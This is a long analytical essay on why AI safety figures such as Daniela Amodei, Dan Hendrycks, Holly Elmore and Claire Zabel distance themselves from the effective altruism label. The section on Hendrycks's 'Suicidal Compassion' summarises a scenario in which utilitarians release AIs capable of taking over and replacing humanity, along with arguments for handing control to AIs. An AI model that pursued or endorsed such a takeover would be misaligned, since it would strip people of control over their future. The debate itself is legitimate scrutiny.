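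Askell's answer fits the record better than Amodei's. She said that effective altruism wasn't a theme of the company, but didn't deny being an effective altruist, then or earlier. Her website still mentioned her pledge prominently, and her doctoral thesis was on how ethics should deal with infinities, a problem that matters mostly to people who want to add up everyone's wellbeing across an unlimited future. A forum member who reviewed this evidence doubted that she was trying to distance herself from effective altruism at all.

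Whether her description of Anthropic was accurate depends partly on what counts as a theme. Nolan and Forlini write that believers in effective altruism have gravitated to OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic, so merely having met some at work would not make the company unusual, but the number of them does. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from March 2026, found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco the month before, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Thirty people are still a small part of Anthropic's staff. Karnofsky, whom Transformer quotes, wrote on LessWrong that many of the company's staff have close social ties to people in AI safety, a careful description of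 the same overlap that doesn't mention effective altruism.

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, published a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". The Amodeis wrote nothing like it, and Mann's post doesn't commit his co-founders to his opinion. But an outsider who has read it will probably not believe that people at Anthropic came across effective altruism only by chance.

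A company can also have a good reason to refuse the label even when its staff would accept it. One participant compared a company that happens to be full of Mormons with one that calls itself a Mormon company. The second has promised to behave in a certain way, and its employees, customers and shareholders can hold it to that promise. On this view, Amodei should have been open about her own history and then said that Anthropic was a business with its own purpose. Another participant found the answers unsurprising, since senior executives of a company then valued at $61.5 billion nearly always talk like this. That may explain why the answers were given, but it isn't evidence that they were accurate.

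Nobody in the argument knew for certain why Amodei had answered as she did. The post's writer thought Anthropic had made "a communications decision" because the name had bad associations in some circles. Sceptics replied that the whole theory rested on 44 words spoken to one magazine, some of them probably off the cuff. Amodei hadn't mentioned FTX, OpenAI or Washington, so the motive is one other people attributed to her.

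### A better answer

Amodei's next known answer, in a later profile of Anthropic, was quite different. She compared herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways, but don't have a political affiliation". The profile also reported that the company had "deep roots" in effective altruism and that both Amodeis had begun giving to GiveWell in their twenties.

The comparison fits the facts much better. In making it, she acknowledges sharing the ideas and denies being a member, without pretending to know little about the movement. A voter who agrees with most of what a party wants but has never joined can truthfully say she isn't a member, but would be lying if she said she'd barely heard of it. The comparison does make her look a little less connected through community and money than she is, because most sympathetic voters haven't married a founder of one of the party's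 main institutions or appointed its chief executive to a body with power over their company.

Forum members noticed the change and disagreed about the reason for it. One thought it was only public relations, because people close to that much money speak to shape opinion. Another found the new position more accurate but thought incentives explained most of the shift, because people had laughed at the Wired answers until Anthropic could no longer maintain them. Both can be right, since a statement made for public relations can still be true.

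Dario Amodei has the longest public record of the three and seems to have said the least about the label. His 2026 statements are about philanthropy. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January essay, he criticised the view, common among rich people in the technology industry, that philanthropy is bound to be fraudulent or useless. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* quotes him calling this attitude "cynical and nihilistic". All seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, quotes Amodei's worry about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

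Effective altruists usually argue that people should give because a donation of a few thousand dollars can save the recipient's life. Amodei's argument is about what happens to a country when a few people own too much of it, and a social democrat with no ties to effective altruism could make it too. So the 80% pledge is weak evidence that he still holds the movement's ideas, though his much earlier promise to give 10% to effective charities is stronger evidence that he once did.

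The pledges could reverse the flow of money between the movement and the founders. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, calculated that the founders' pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion if Anthropic went public at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. The founders haven't said that the money will go to effective altruist causes, and nobody can force them to pay. But if even a modest share did, the movement's largest donors would be people who say they don't belong to it.

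### Dan Hendrycks

Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, was in his twenties when his centre published its one-sentence statement on AI and extinction in May 2023. Time reported in a profile of him that more than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it. The profile never mentions effective altruism, but when other journalists raised the subject, he said he wasn't part of the movement. People usually cite his denial in a Bloomberg newsletter of 27 June 2024.

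Soon afterwards, someone on the EA Forum asked how he could say he wasn't an effective altruist. The writer cited a July 2023 Boston Globe report that effective altruism had influenced him from his first year at university. He had also gone through 80,000 Hours' programme, and he worried that AI might end humanity. After his PhD, he had started a safety organisation when he could have joined an AI company, and his centre had taken $13 million from Open Philanthropy and FTX's foundation.

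Each item is weaker evidence than it looks that Hendrycks was an effective altruist. 80,000 Hours advises anyone interested in the problems it considers important, whether or not they like effective altruism, and many people worry about extinction. One forum member replied that plenty of people who hate the movement would readily take its money. Another had accepted its money and attended its conferences but did not consider themselves "an EA", so they saw nothing odd or dishonest in Hendrycks's position. They conceded that he might sometimes say he wasn't one because it sounded better.

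The money does tie Hendrycks to effective altruism. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a second-hand profile, adds that he held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy and told the Globe that Open Philanthropy was his centre's "primary funder". If that is right, he was telling reporters about the money a year before the Bloomberg piece. He would have been acknowledging that his centre depended on Open Philanthropy while denying that he was an effective altruist, which is consistent.

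Hendrycks then replied on the forum, in more detail than he had given the press. He wrote that he had found the Bay Area's effective altruists "intellectually dissatisfying" on AI risk ever since he started his PhD at Berkeley. In his view, they complained too much for what they contributed and had too much ego for their skill. He said they had tended to theorise about deep learning when they should have relied on experiments, and had deferred to one another so much that they all ended up thinking alike. They had been "the only game in town on AI risk for a long time", he wrote, and he hoped that AI safety would outgrow them.

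He also disagreed about ethics. He wasn't a "strong axiological longtermist", someone who thinks the value of what people do now depends mostly on its effects in the far future. He gave weight to what people deserve and to special obligations, such as a parent's to a child, which count for little in an impartial calculation of total wellbeing. In September 2026, AI Frontiers, a magazine that he edits and his centre funds, published his attack on utilitarians at AI companies.

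The replies were fairly friendly, but some people thought he was rejecting a caricature. A person doesn't have to live near Berkeley, accept strong longtermism or deny having any special obligations to count as an effective altruist. One member who shared many of his complaints about the Bay Area thought he was mistaking one narrow group for the whole movement. Another answered that there is no official test, and that people often leave a community because they can't stand one part of it and are entitled to do so even if most of the community is different. This member guessed that calling oneself an effective altruist no longer helped the typical established AI safety researcher, so one with any serious reservation had no reason to do it.

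That last remark is a reason for suspicion as well as a defence. Hendrycks had an incentive to deny the label in 2024, and his account of having disliked the community for years also dates from then. He was already a doctoral student at Berkeley in 2021, so if his account is accurate, his doubts are older than FTX's collapse. A written complaint from those years would confirm his account. Without one, the best support for it is that his objections are specific. They concern the use of experiments and habits of deference, and someone inventing an excuse for a journalist would probably have chosen something simpler.

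His career since then has not followed the community's preferences either. In 2023 he became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although his own centre's newsletter had warned that a new competitor would leave less time for safety. He told Time that he took a salary of one dollar a year and no shares, and he stood by the warning.

His denial is believable as a statement about 2024. He had been close to the movement's ideas as a student and shared its fear of extinction, but he rejected some of its ethics and much of its Bay Area community. The grants show that its funders approved of his work. His first year at university and his time with 80,000 Hours would undermine any claim that effective altruism had played no part in his life, but his critics on the forum accused him only of denying that he was a member.

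### The founders of the Future of Life Institute

The person who accused Hendrycks also wrote that the founders of the Future of Life Institute had "done the same thing". That accusation is much weaker. The accuser linked to a newsletter article but didn't quote any founder or specify who had denied what. The founders may have said that they had never been effective altruists, that they had stopped being ones, or that they knew little about the movement.

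The founders also have different histories, so they should be judged separately. Tallinn, one of the founders, has been among effective altruism's largest funders and must know the movement well, so a claim that he knew little about it would not be credible. But if he said that he funds work on existential risk because he is afraid of extinction, and has never thought of himself as an effective altruist, his donations would be consistent with that. His donations aren't evidence of how his co-founders see themselves.

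Hendrycks's accuser also said in the same discussion that they had eventually met many AI safety scientists who had nothing to do with effective altruism, longtermism or predictions of doom. Because these scientists didn't publish open letters or set up political funds, and no billionaire paid for their work, the accuser said, outsiders got the impression that effective altruists ran the whole field. The label never fit these scientists, but journalists don't ask them about it, which may explain why the people discussed above keep getting the question.

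## Which disagreements of principle made people drop the label?

Some AI safety advocates say they were effective altruists but later changed their minds about the ideas. One of them, a researcher who works on preventing extinction from AI, said so in reply to Reardon's essay *The soul of EA is in trouble*, which described a "tidal wave" of people who had stopped calling themselves effective altruists and now said only that they worked on AI safety. The researcher admitted to looking like part of this trend, having gone from "EA" to "EA-adjacent", but denied that FTX or public relations had anything to do with the change.

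Reardon answered that this could still be a rationalisation, and asked which beliefs had changed. The researcher said they now rejected moral realism (the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them), radical impartiality, utilitarianism and longtermism. They cared much more about the people and animals closest to them. They saw improving the world as a form of cooperation that leaves most people better off, not as a duty.

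Three of those four beliefs are optional for effective altruists. MacAskill wrote his 2019 definition for people with many different moral views, and a member who donates to malaria charities may not accept longtermism. Impartiality is much more central to the movement. Someone who thinks it right, and not just natural, to care more about friends than strangers has a real disagreement with effective altruism. The researcher also thanked the movement's donors for supporting their work, so they probably weren't trying to hide a connection.

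Others have given similar but vaguer accounts. One person attends a local effective altruism group and has made large changes to their life because of it, but disagrees with some of its core philosophy and feels that calling themselves a member would be untrue. A commenter on Matt Reardon's essay about FTX trauma, who had identified as an effective altruist for a few years, suggested the label "post-EA". They wrote that the movement had inspired them, but that they no longer found many of its tools worth crediting to it.

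### Hendrycks on utilitarians and AI

Dan Hendrycks, who had been telling journalists since at least 2024 that he wasn't an effective altruist, attacked impartiality at length in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He criticizes total utilitarianism, which holds that we should maximize the total pleasure of all sentient beings minus their suffering, regardless of whose it is. Hendrycks finds this impartiality chilling even when only humans are involved. He cites the philosopher Peter Singer's admiration for Paul Farmer, a physician who considered it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his own daughter more than other children.

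Hendrycks then argues that if AIs are sentient, a total utilitarian should count their pleasure as much as anyone's. There could be far more AIs than people, and each might be capable of much more happiness, or need less energy to produce it. Suppose that ten billion humans have one unit of wellbeing each, and that the same resources could support a trillion AIs with ten units each. The totals would be ten billion and ten trillion, so a total utilitarian should prefer the world with the AIs, even if it has no humans in it. Hendrycks thinks AI companies could build what critics of utilitarianism have long called a "utility monster", a creature so good at turning resources into pleasure that utilitarianism would require giving it everything.

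Hendrycks quotes a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which calls such a creature a "super-beneficiary". The paper describes a compromise in which the AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the humans' share to a terrarium. He thinks the compromise still shows whom utilitarians would choose if they couldn't have both. He also points out that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans. The replacement of humanity by happy AIs would be an hx-risk but hardly an x-risk.

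Hendrycks concedes that perhaps nobody he names at an AI company would endorse human extinction, but he fears that they would accept a risk of it. In his example, the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge, but utilitarians at a company release AIs capable of taking over because they believe that AIs with utilitarian values would make better decisions than human leaders. According to Hendrycks, Matthew Adelstein, the newsletter writer who disputed Sacks's theory about propaganda, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Hendrycks wants the American government to treat utilitarian influence in the industry as an "insider threat" and to block it once AI can do more of the research.

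His philosophical argument is stronger than his evidence about the companies. Total utilitarianism does have the implication he describes, given his assumptions about AI wellbeing, and its defenders have to accept that or explain it away. But his evidence about Anthropic's leaders consists of who lived with whom and who married whom. Those connections show that the leaders know effective altruists, but they don't show what the leaders think about replacing humanity. A Trump adviser's memo used the same connections later that month.

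Hendrycks also relies on Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. Critch thinks another 5% or so would accept it because AI would be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and they describe the industry rather than effective altruists. AI Frontiers quotes famous people who welcome AI successors, such as the computer scientist Rich Sutton, but it presents them as accelerationists. Hendrycks argues that utilitarians are more dangerous because they sound kind.

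Five days after Hendrycks's essay appeared, The Free Press published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* by Sankar (2026), an executive at the defence software company Palantir. Sankar similarly objected that effective altruists see no reason to put one country or one species first. But Sankar concluded that they wanted to keep Americans from using AI, while Hendrycks had warned that they might let AI replace everyone. People who reject impartiality can therefore still disagree about AI policy.

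### The replies, and Eigenism

An EA Forum member shared Hendrycks's essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. The member disagreed with its conclusions but thought it was well informed, and said that effective altruists needed to be ready to answer it.

One commenter replied that effective altruists don't seem relaxed about human extinction, since they worry about it "almost obsessively". Even a committed utilitarian might want humans to stay in control, because AIs may feel nothing, suffer, or build a bad future. Effective altruists also don't have to be utilitarians, though this is a weaker defense than it seems, because Hendrycks only called the movement "utilitarian-aligned" and many members do lean that way.

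Another commenter argued that wanting a universe of happy AIs is no reason to build superintelligence now, because a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what its makers intended) would pursue something arbitrary and wouldn't serve anyone's wellbeing, including other AIs'. Someone else doubted this, since a misaligned AI might look after its own wellbeing very well while wiping out humans. The first commenter's argument is a good answer to anyone who would rush ahead carelessly, but it doesn't address Hendrycks's example, in which people hand over power because they trust the AIs' values. Progress on alignment could make that mistake more tempting.

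The first commenter also objected that Hendrycks treats impartiality as false because he dislikes where it leads, and said that slave owners would have disliked where it led too. The complaint is fair, since the essay spends little time on whether impartiality is true. But the comparison is a bit unfair, because slave owners were defending a privilege, whereas most people would object to human extinction on behalf of strangers as well as themselves.

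Hendrycks's alternative is Eigenism, which holds that individuals should care more about the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to. Unlike a utilitarian, who weighs everyone's wellbeing equally, an Eigenist gives more weight to their own daughter's wellbeing than to a stranger's, so the right answer can differ from person to person. Hendrycks thinks this matches common sense, because parents can put their children first and still feel compassion for strangers. He also thinks it gives people a reason to preserve their own societies, so they could show AIs some consideration without letting AIs replace them.

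A critic on the forum pointed out that people often feel closer to others of their own sex, race or nation, and asked whether Eigenism made sexism morally correct. Hendrycks denies that his theory supports racism. The critic also cited a table in the Eigenism paper that gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined, which few people would call common sense.

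It may be hard to avoid this result and keep the protection for humans. Giving distant AIs small weights wouldn't be enough by itself, because enough of them would still outweigh humanity. An Eigenist who wants to rule that out has to limit the total weight of all distant beings, and the same limit would apply to distant people. Connections can also change. Someone who talks to a chatbot all day may be more closely connected to it than to most humans.

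Hendrycks had already mentioned special obligations when he explained himself on the forum in 2024, so Eigenism doesn't look like an excuse he invented once effective altruism became unpopular in Washington. The researcher who answered Reardon also gave more weight to people who were closer.

### Why a pause campaigner left

Holly Elmore left because of how effective altruists behave towards AI companies. She had been one of the movement's leaders for a decade, as an organiser at Harvard and an employee of Rethink Priorities. She now runs PauseAI US, which wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, written in late 2025, she told the forum that she no longer considered herself a member.

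Elmore is very probably the PauseAI commenter who told Reardon that they still endorsed effective altruism's principles. That commenter was angry at friends whose panic after FTX's collapse had damaged the movement. A month after the collapse, Elmore (2022), in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, had asked effective altruists not to tear down their own institutions over Bankman-Fried's fraud. She and the commenter also both describe PauseAI as a coalition that doesn't require anyone to share effective altruism's beliefs.

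Elmore's earlier statements support her account of why she left. In February 2024, after a protest at OpenAI, she wrote that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation but that she herself was "an EA". This was fifteen months after FTX failed and three months after the OpenAI board crisis, when anyone worried about reputation had plenty of reason to drop the name. She also thinks the movement accepted too much blame for FTX. In her view, the average member had no part in Bankman-Fried's crimes but is complicit in what she calls "safetywashing" OpenAI and Anthropic, which means helping the companies look safer than they are.

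The disagreement began over whether to involve the public. Elmore described it in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 interview with Shapira, a podcast host who supports her group. When she first came to believe that AI was dangerous, she asked why nobody was telling people, and members of the movement answered that it sounded too weird. They wanted to solve the problem themselves with technical research. After ChatGPT came out, polls found that most American adults supported a six-month pause, and she expected the movement to act on that support. It showed little enthusiasm, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her what she considered "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause.

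She now says that Open Philanthropy was serving Anthropic's interests and lied to her. Her suspicion is understandable, because Open Philanthropy's co-founder was married to Anthropic's president. But she offers no document that shows what Open Philanthropy's staff were thinking, and they could also have thought that a pause was a bad idea or that protests wouldn't achieve one.

Elmore also complained about careers, calling the movement's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". She argued that young researchers can do useful work elsewhere, but people trained in AI safety drift towards the leading companies because the most admired jobs are there. In her view, members of the movement then find it harder to oppose what the companies do, because their friends work there. She told Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

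One former effective altruist had stayed for years, insisting on her own version of the philosophy, but came to think that lending it her name endorsed things she opposed. She argued that anyone who benefits from a shared name is partly responsible for what the people in charge do with it. When members protested that she wasn't describing them, she replied that they could leave too. After FTX, some members had also felt responsible, but had stayed to put things right. One person who works on global health told her that they called themselves an effective altruist because they wanted to find the best ways to help others, and didn't see why that committed them to anything more.

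Others in AI safety agreed with parts of what she said. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he had struggled with courage himself while working at OpenAI, and that the companies had made it "cool to race forward". Esben Kran, a technical researcher, said that the policy professionals he met were afraid to mention extinction or a pause.

But Elmore's picture of the whole community is too negative. A reply to her farewell post, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, quoted a survey of EA Forum users in which 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause now, and 21% wanted one if a particular event or threshold made it necessary. Only 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American lab. One person who objected to her generalisations had given PauseAI $30,000.

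Another participant thought these replies missed the critic's point, and that she was criticising people who give AI a double-digit chance of killing everyone but stay friendly with the companies building it, or take salaries from them. The survey doesn't address that criticism, because it measured what people wanted, not whom they worked with.

### Anthropic's money

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, Hendrycks's magazine published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), which combined Hendrycks's complaint with Elmore's. Williams argued that the movement was too closely tied to AI companies and too willing to let AIs inherit the future, and that "humanists" should take the lead.

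The timing mattered because the share sale turned a lot of paper wealth into money that people could give away. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) wrote that Anthropic now employed many new millionaires and billionaires who were openly or privately effective altruists, or at least curious about the movement. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) estimated that employees and founders of AI companies could have well over $100 billion for philanthropy once the largest companies had gone public. Both publications are hostile to effective altruism, but the pledges are real.

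Effective altruism encouraged people to work on AI safety, and some of them joined Anthropic and became rich. If they give to causes they believe in, some of their money will go to groups that evaluate AI companies or lobby for laws to restrain them. Those groups would depend on donors whose wealth depends on the companies' share prices, and anyone campaigning for a pause in AI development would be asking those donors to support a policy that would make them poorer.

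People often compare this money with FTX's, and in one respect it is much safer. Transformer reported that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations that employees had made from legitimately earned shares. The conflict of interest would remain, however, and would be worst if Anthropic did well.

Joe Carlsmith faced this conflict when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. According to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, Elmore's whole comment was "Sellout". Carlsmith had raised the issue himself in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit, or to see his shares lose value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, when his job might require him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release. That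 is a good question even if Carlsmith is sincere.

Critics haven't shown that Anthropic's money changed any particular group's position. But a conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's judgement more carefully, and for some people it is also a reason not to call themselves effective altruists alongside them.

### The case for working with the companies

Effective altruists who work with AI companies usually argue that the companies will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better if some of the people there are afraid of it. Safety researchers also need access to the strongest models. Despite his criticism, Kran works with the companies when he thinks it improves safety. Employees can also put pressure on their employers. The July 2026 letter asking the government for a slowdown would have been much less influential if everyone worried about AI had refused to work at the companies.

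Elmore calls this reasoning the "Anthropic defense". She says people justify their actions by comparing them with what would happen otherwise, and get to make up that alternative themselves. She also thinks it is unacceptable that safety research depends on companies' permission to study their models. She would prefer outside regulators with real power over the companies.

Carl Shulman, who declined to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, has made a more specific argument against campaigning for an early pause. In a passage that David Denkenberger quoted to Elmore, Shulman reasoned that a pause would do more good later, when AI is more dangerous and developing faster, and that a voluntary pause now might use up the chance of a later one. He also argued that it would use up political support that could go towards alignment research and government supervision. He was more open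 to a binding agreement among the great powers. Elmore replied that Shulman had told her he was objecting to unilateral pauses, which PauseAI doesn't advocate. She also thinks the idea will become more popular as people get used to it, so campaigners have to start asking long before they expect to win.

She has the better argument about public opinion, since few political demands succeed the first time people hear them. Shulman's worry about a weak, voluntary pause is still reasonable, and a person can share it without being loyal to Anthropic.

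In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander answers people who think companies talk about extinction to sell products or keep out competitors. He points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. This is convincing, but it doesn't address Elmore's accusation that many of the people who give these warnings believe them and work for the companies anyway.

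One commenter told Elmore that reasonable people could disagree about the facts: how the public would receive a pause movement, how much safety work is possible inside an AI company, and how likely a catastrophe is. If so, both sides could be applying the same principles. Elmore insisted that the disagreement went deeper, because effective altruists assumed they had to stay on good terms with the companies.

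### Too hostile to AI

Some people at AI companies may have dropped the label for the opposite reason. A commenter on Reardon's essay suggested that Anthropic employees avoid it mainly because they disagree with the movement about AI, and that this probably matters more to them than FTX. The movement's AI safety wing still thinks it important to debate whether anyone should try to build AGI, while Anthropic has already decided to try. The commenter's explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about other people's motives.

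Some effective altruists reacted with hostility when researchers who had received AI safety funding founded Mechanize, a start-up that critics accused of speeding up AI. They called it a betrayal. One of the founders objected to the words "sellout" and "traitor", and others in the discussion thought such language would discourage honest debate.

Elmore expects the movement, if it survives, to split into people who support the AI industry and people who oppose it. Another of Reardon's commenters felt that effective altruism's organisations and philosophy had already drifted away from them. They wanted a simple word for someone inspired by the early movement, but had kept "effective altruist" because they didn't want to leave the name to the wing they disagreed with.

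## Why do some want AI safety kept separate even though they still admire effective altruism?

A person can want AI safety kept separate from effective altruism without having any complaint about the movement. Claire Zabel's *EA and Longtermism* (2023) argues at length for separating them, and Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that worked to grow the movement's longtermist wing. She wrote the essay as a retreat memo in July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed, so the scandal can't have been her original reason. By the time she posted it on the EA Forum the following June, with light edits, she held most of her conclusions more strongly.

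### Recruiting on the risk itself

Zabel thought that by 2022 people no longer had to accept effective altruism to decide to work on AI risk. Many of her colleagues had started out wanting to help others as much as possible, then encountered arguments about how large the future could be, and only then turned to extinction risk. Ten years earlier, when the danger looked remote, few people would have worked on it without such a philosophy. But AI had since advanced so visibly that, in her view, people only had to believe the danger was large and close.

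She proposed a thought experiment in which everyone working on these risks wakes up with no memory of how they got there and is shown the evidence. To recruit others, they would say that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a few people were being reckless with technology, and that it would be noble to stop them. They would hardly start by teaching recruits a demanding moral philosophy.

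She thought the movement was losing recruits who agreed with its ideas but chose to do something that excited them more, perhaps because the ideas seemed too utilitarian or too abstract. The word "longtermism" made this worse, since it suggested far-off problems to people who were supposed to be alarmed about the near future.

Vanessa, one of the first people to reply, didn't need the philosophy to work on AI risk. She had made reducing existential risk from AI her "life mission", but she wasn't a longtermist and wasn't sure she was an effective altruist. She cared far more about herself and the people around her than about strangers. She was also willing to hire people who didn't care about AI risk, as long as they were talented and found the mathematics interesting.

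Vanessa's values do sometimes lead to different conclusions from a longtermist's. She said that a disaster killing 99.99% of people would be about as bad as extinction by her standards, because she and everyone she knew would still die. A longtermist would think it far less bad, because the survivors could rebuild.

Another commenter, Arepo, saw a problem for Zabel. If the pitch is that you and your family might die, a nuclear war that kills 90% of people should matter nearly as much as extinction. But people who work on existential risk often give such a war much lower priority, so a recruit who had joined out of fear for their children might feel misled. David Nash, the organiser who in 2021 had not wanted to tie his identity to the movement, suggested simply recruiting people to AI safety or biosecurity by name. He thought more people, especially senior professionals, were interested in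 those fields than in "existential risk". That avoids most of Arepo's problem, because someone who joins an AI safety organisation expects to work on AI.

Zabel gave the main evidence against her own proposal. In 2022 she knew of relatively few people working full time on AI or biological risks who had come because of the risk alone. A surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism, even allowing for the effort spent recruiting there, though she thought this was less true by 2023. Nick Laing, who works on global health, suspected that people kept going because of the philosophy. He expected many people to agree that extinction would be bad but very few to devote their lives to preventing it, and he compared a campaign without deeper ideas to a house built on sand. He still wanted someone to try it and hoped to be proved wrong.

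### Honesty with newcomers

Zabel also felt uneasy about introducing people to effective altruism when the organisers wanted and expected them to focus on something more specific. A student who comes to a meeting about how to do good, and learns that the organisers measure success by how many students go into AI safety, has some reason to feel tricked. Someone who joins a group for reducing existential risk knows its purpose from the start. Zabel also thought effective altruism tended to disappoint people, because it could look like an accessible way to be a good person but turn out to be elitist and far from its roots.

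The commenter JBentham pointed out that her alternative could be dishonest too. A recruiter who is motivated mainly by the trillions of people who might live in the future, but talks only about the listener's children, is using an argument they don't find the most compelling. JBentham suggested that recruiters be open about their own views and say that other people have different reasons. This seems right, and it would be easy for an AI safety group to do, since a recruiter who expects dangerous AI within ten years can sincerely give both reasons.

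### Room for people who disagree

Some disagreements inside effective altruism are unrelated to AI but still cause trouble for people who work on it. Zabel gave the example of a researcher who wants to discuss freely whether insects can feel, and a colleague who works on policy in the US government and needs to look respectable. Neither is doing anything wrong, but they make each other's work harder if they share a name and a conference. She also relayed an argument from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, that insisting AI matters much more than malaria is socially awkward in a group that includes people working on malaria.

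Religion is another difficulty. A commenter on Scott Alexander's *Long-termism vs. Existential Risk* (2022), which made a case close to Zabel's, warned that many Christians, Muslims and conservatives would not think a post-human future run by AIs was worth saving. The commenter thought believers could be open to long-term thinking, since people who take a long view of their own souls might easily take one of humanity, but that enthusiasm for leaving ordinary human life behind would alienate them. A group that only asks people to help prevent a catastrophe doesn't need them to agree about what should come afterwards. PauseAI's organisers gave much the same reason for keeping their coalition separate from effective altruism.

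Something similar could put academics off. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra of Harvard, who compared their wariness to the "suspicion you have about someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She was describing attitudes toward the whole community of researchers focused on existential risk, so a new name alone would probably not have reassured academics. They would have needed to see people they already respected doing the work.

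Zabel wanted a "medium-sized reallocation" of recruiting effort for a few years, without abandoning effective altruism. She said she disagreed with people who wanted to stop using the movement's terms. She could imagine the two causes conflicting in the future if effective altruists came to think that the wellbeing of digital minds mattered more than preventing misaligned AI. Someone who had only ever cared about extinction would then be a less useful ally. Hendrycks later treated this possibility as a reason to keep utilitarians away from AI companies.

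### Two fields instead of one

In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Barnes (September 2023) proposed that effective altruism and AI safety should "grow into new fields rather than into eachother". AI safety would grow among machine-learning researchers, and effective altruism would grow in other causes and as a movement in its own right. He called this rough, very uncertain speculation.

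His model was global health. By a commenter's rough estimate, effective altruists spent about $400 million on it in 2021, equal to about 0.6% of the nearly $70 billion the world spent on development assistance for health. Nobody would assume that a doctor who works on malaria is an effective altruist, so the doctor never has to deny it. AI safety was different because, as the philosopher Michael Plant put it in a reply, it "grew up inside EA". Plant compared the movement to a university, where people find out what they want to do and then leave to do it. The university still matters once they have left, because new students keep arriving.

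MacAskill had reached a similar conclusion, and a commenter quoted him under Barnes's post. He wrote that AI safety was now big enough to "have its own movement, separate from EA". He wanted more money and people for AI safety, but he feared it would "end up eating EA". He had noticed social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought local groups were especially vulnerable, because it is much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He also wanted effective altruism to survive in case AI progress slowed or the argument for AI safety proved wrong in some important way.

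MacAskill was trying to protect effective altruism from AI safety's success, whereas most people after FTX talked about protecting AI safety from effective altruism's reputation. Others felt this more personally. Laing asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth attending, and they estimated that about 10% of attendees would focus on global health. He found that encouraging, but said that half as many would have made him hesitate. Zabel had heard from people in global health and animal welfare who felt that the AI wing was damaging their reputations. Separate organisations would therefore protect both groups, since a scandal over shrimp farming or an AI laboratory would be less likely to hurt the other group's reputation.

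David Manheim, who agreed with most of this, said that in his experience many of the movement's AI safety people didn't accept its central ideas. They wanted to stop a particular threat, which he was happy for them to do, but they had not adopted cause neutrality, the willingness to switch to whatever problem turns out to matter most. He also thought the field was already outgrowing the movement, since the British government's AI groups alone must have hired about a hundred people. For these people, separation would formalize a division that already existed.

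Not everyone wanted AI safety kept separate from effective altruism. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller hoped the two fields would overlap more. Writing about what advanced AI would mean for animals, he complained that AI safety researchers considered only human interests, when there are some 70,000 other vertebrate species. A field that recruits people through fear for their own families may well produce fewer people who consider how AI would affect animals.

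By November, Barnes was "mildly against" a shift away from longtermism towards "global catastrophic risks", meaning disasters on a worldwide scale, which he described in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023). One of his examples was Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy, whose new name, GCR Capacity Building, no longer included "EA" or "longtermist". He thought the shift might bring in more resources, but that it would neglect longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes and might make the community think less clearly.

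### The reasons organisations published

Organisations had begun dropping the movement's name before the 2022 scandal. In March 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), which aims to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, announced that it would stop using the Effective Altruism Foundation brand. The first reason it gave was that its strategy had changed and it now focused on building a research community for that one problem.

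The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a bigger change in March 2025. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025), posted on the EA Forum, said the organisation would put its new effort into AI, which it had ranked as the most pressing problem since 2016. According to 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it now considered AGI by 2030 plausible and wanted to help more people work on the risks before governments and companies settled the rules. It would do less to build the effective altruism community, and little or no research into careers outside AI.

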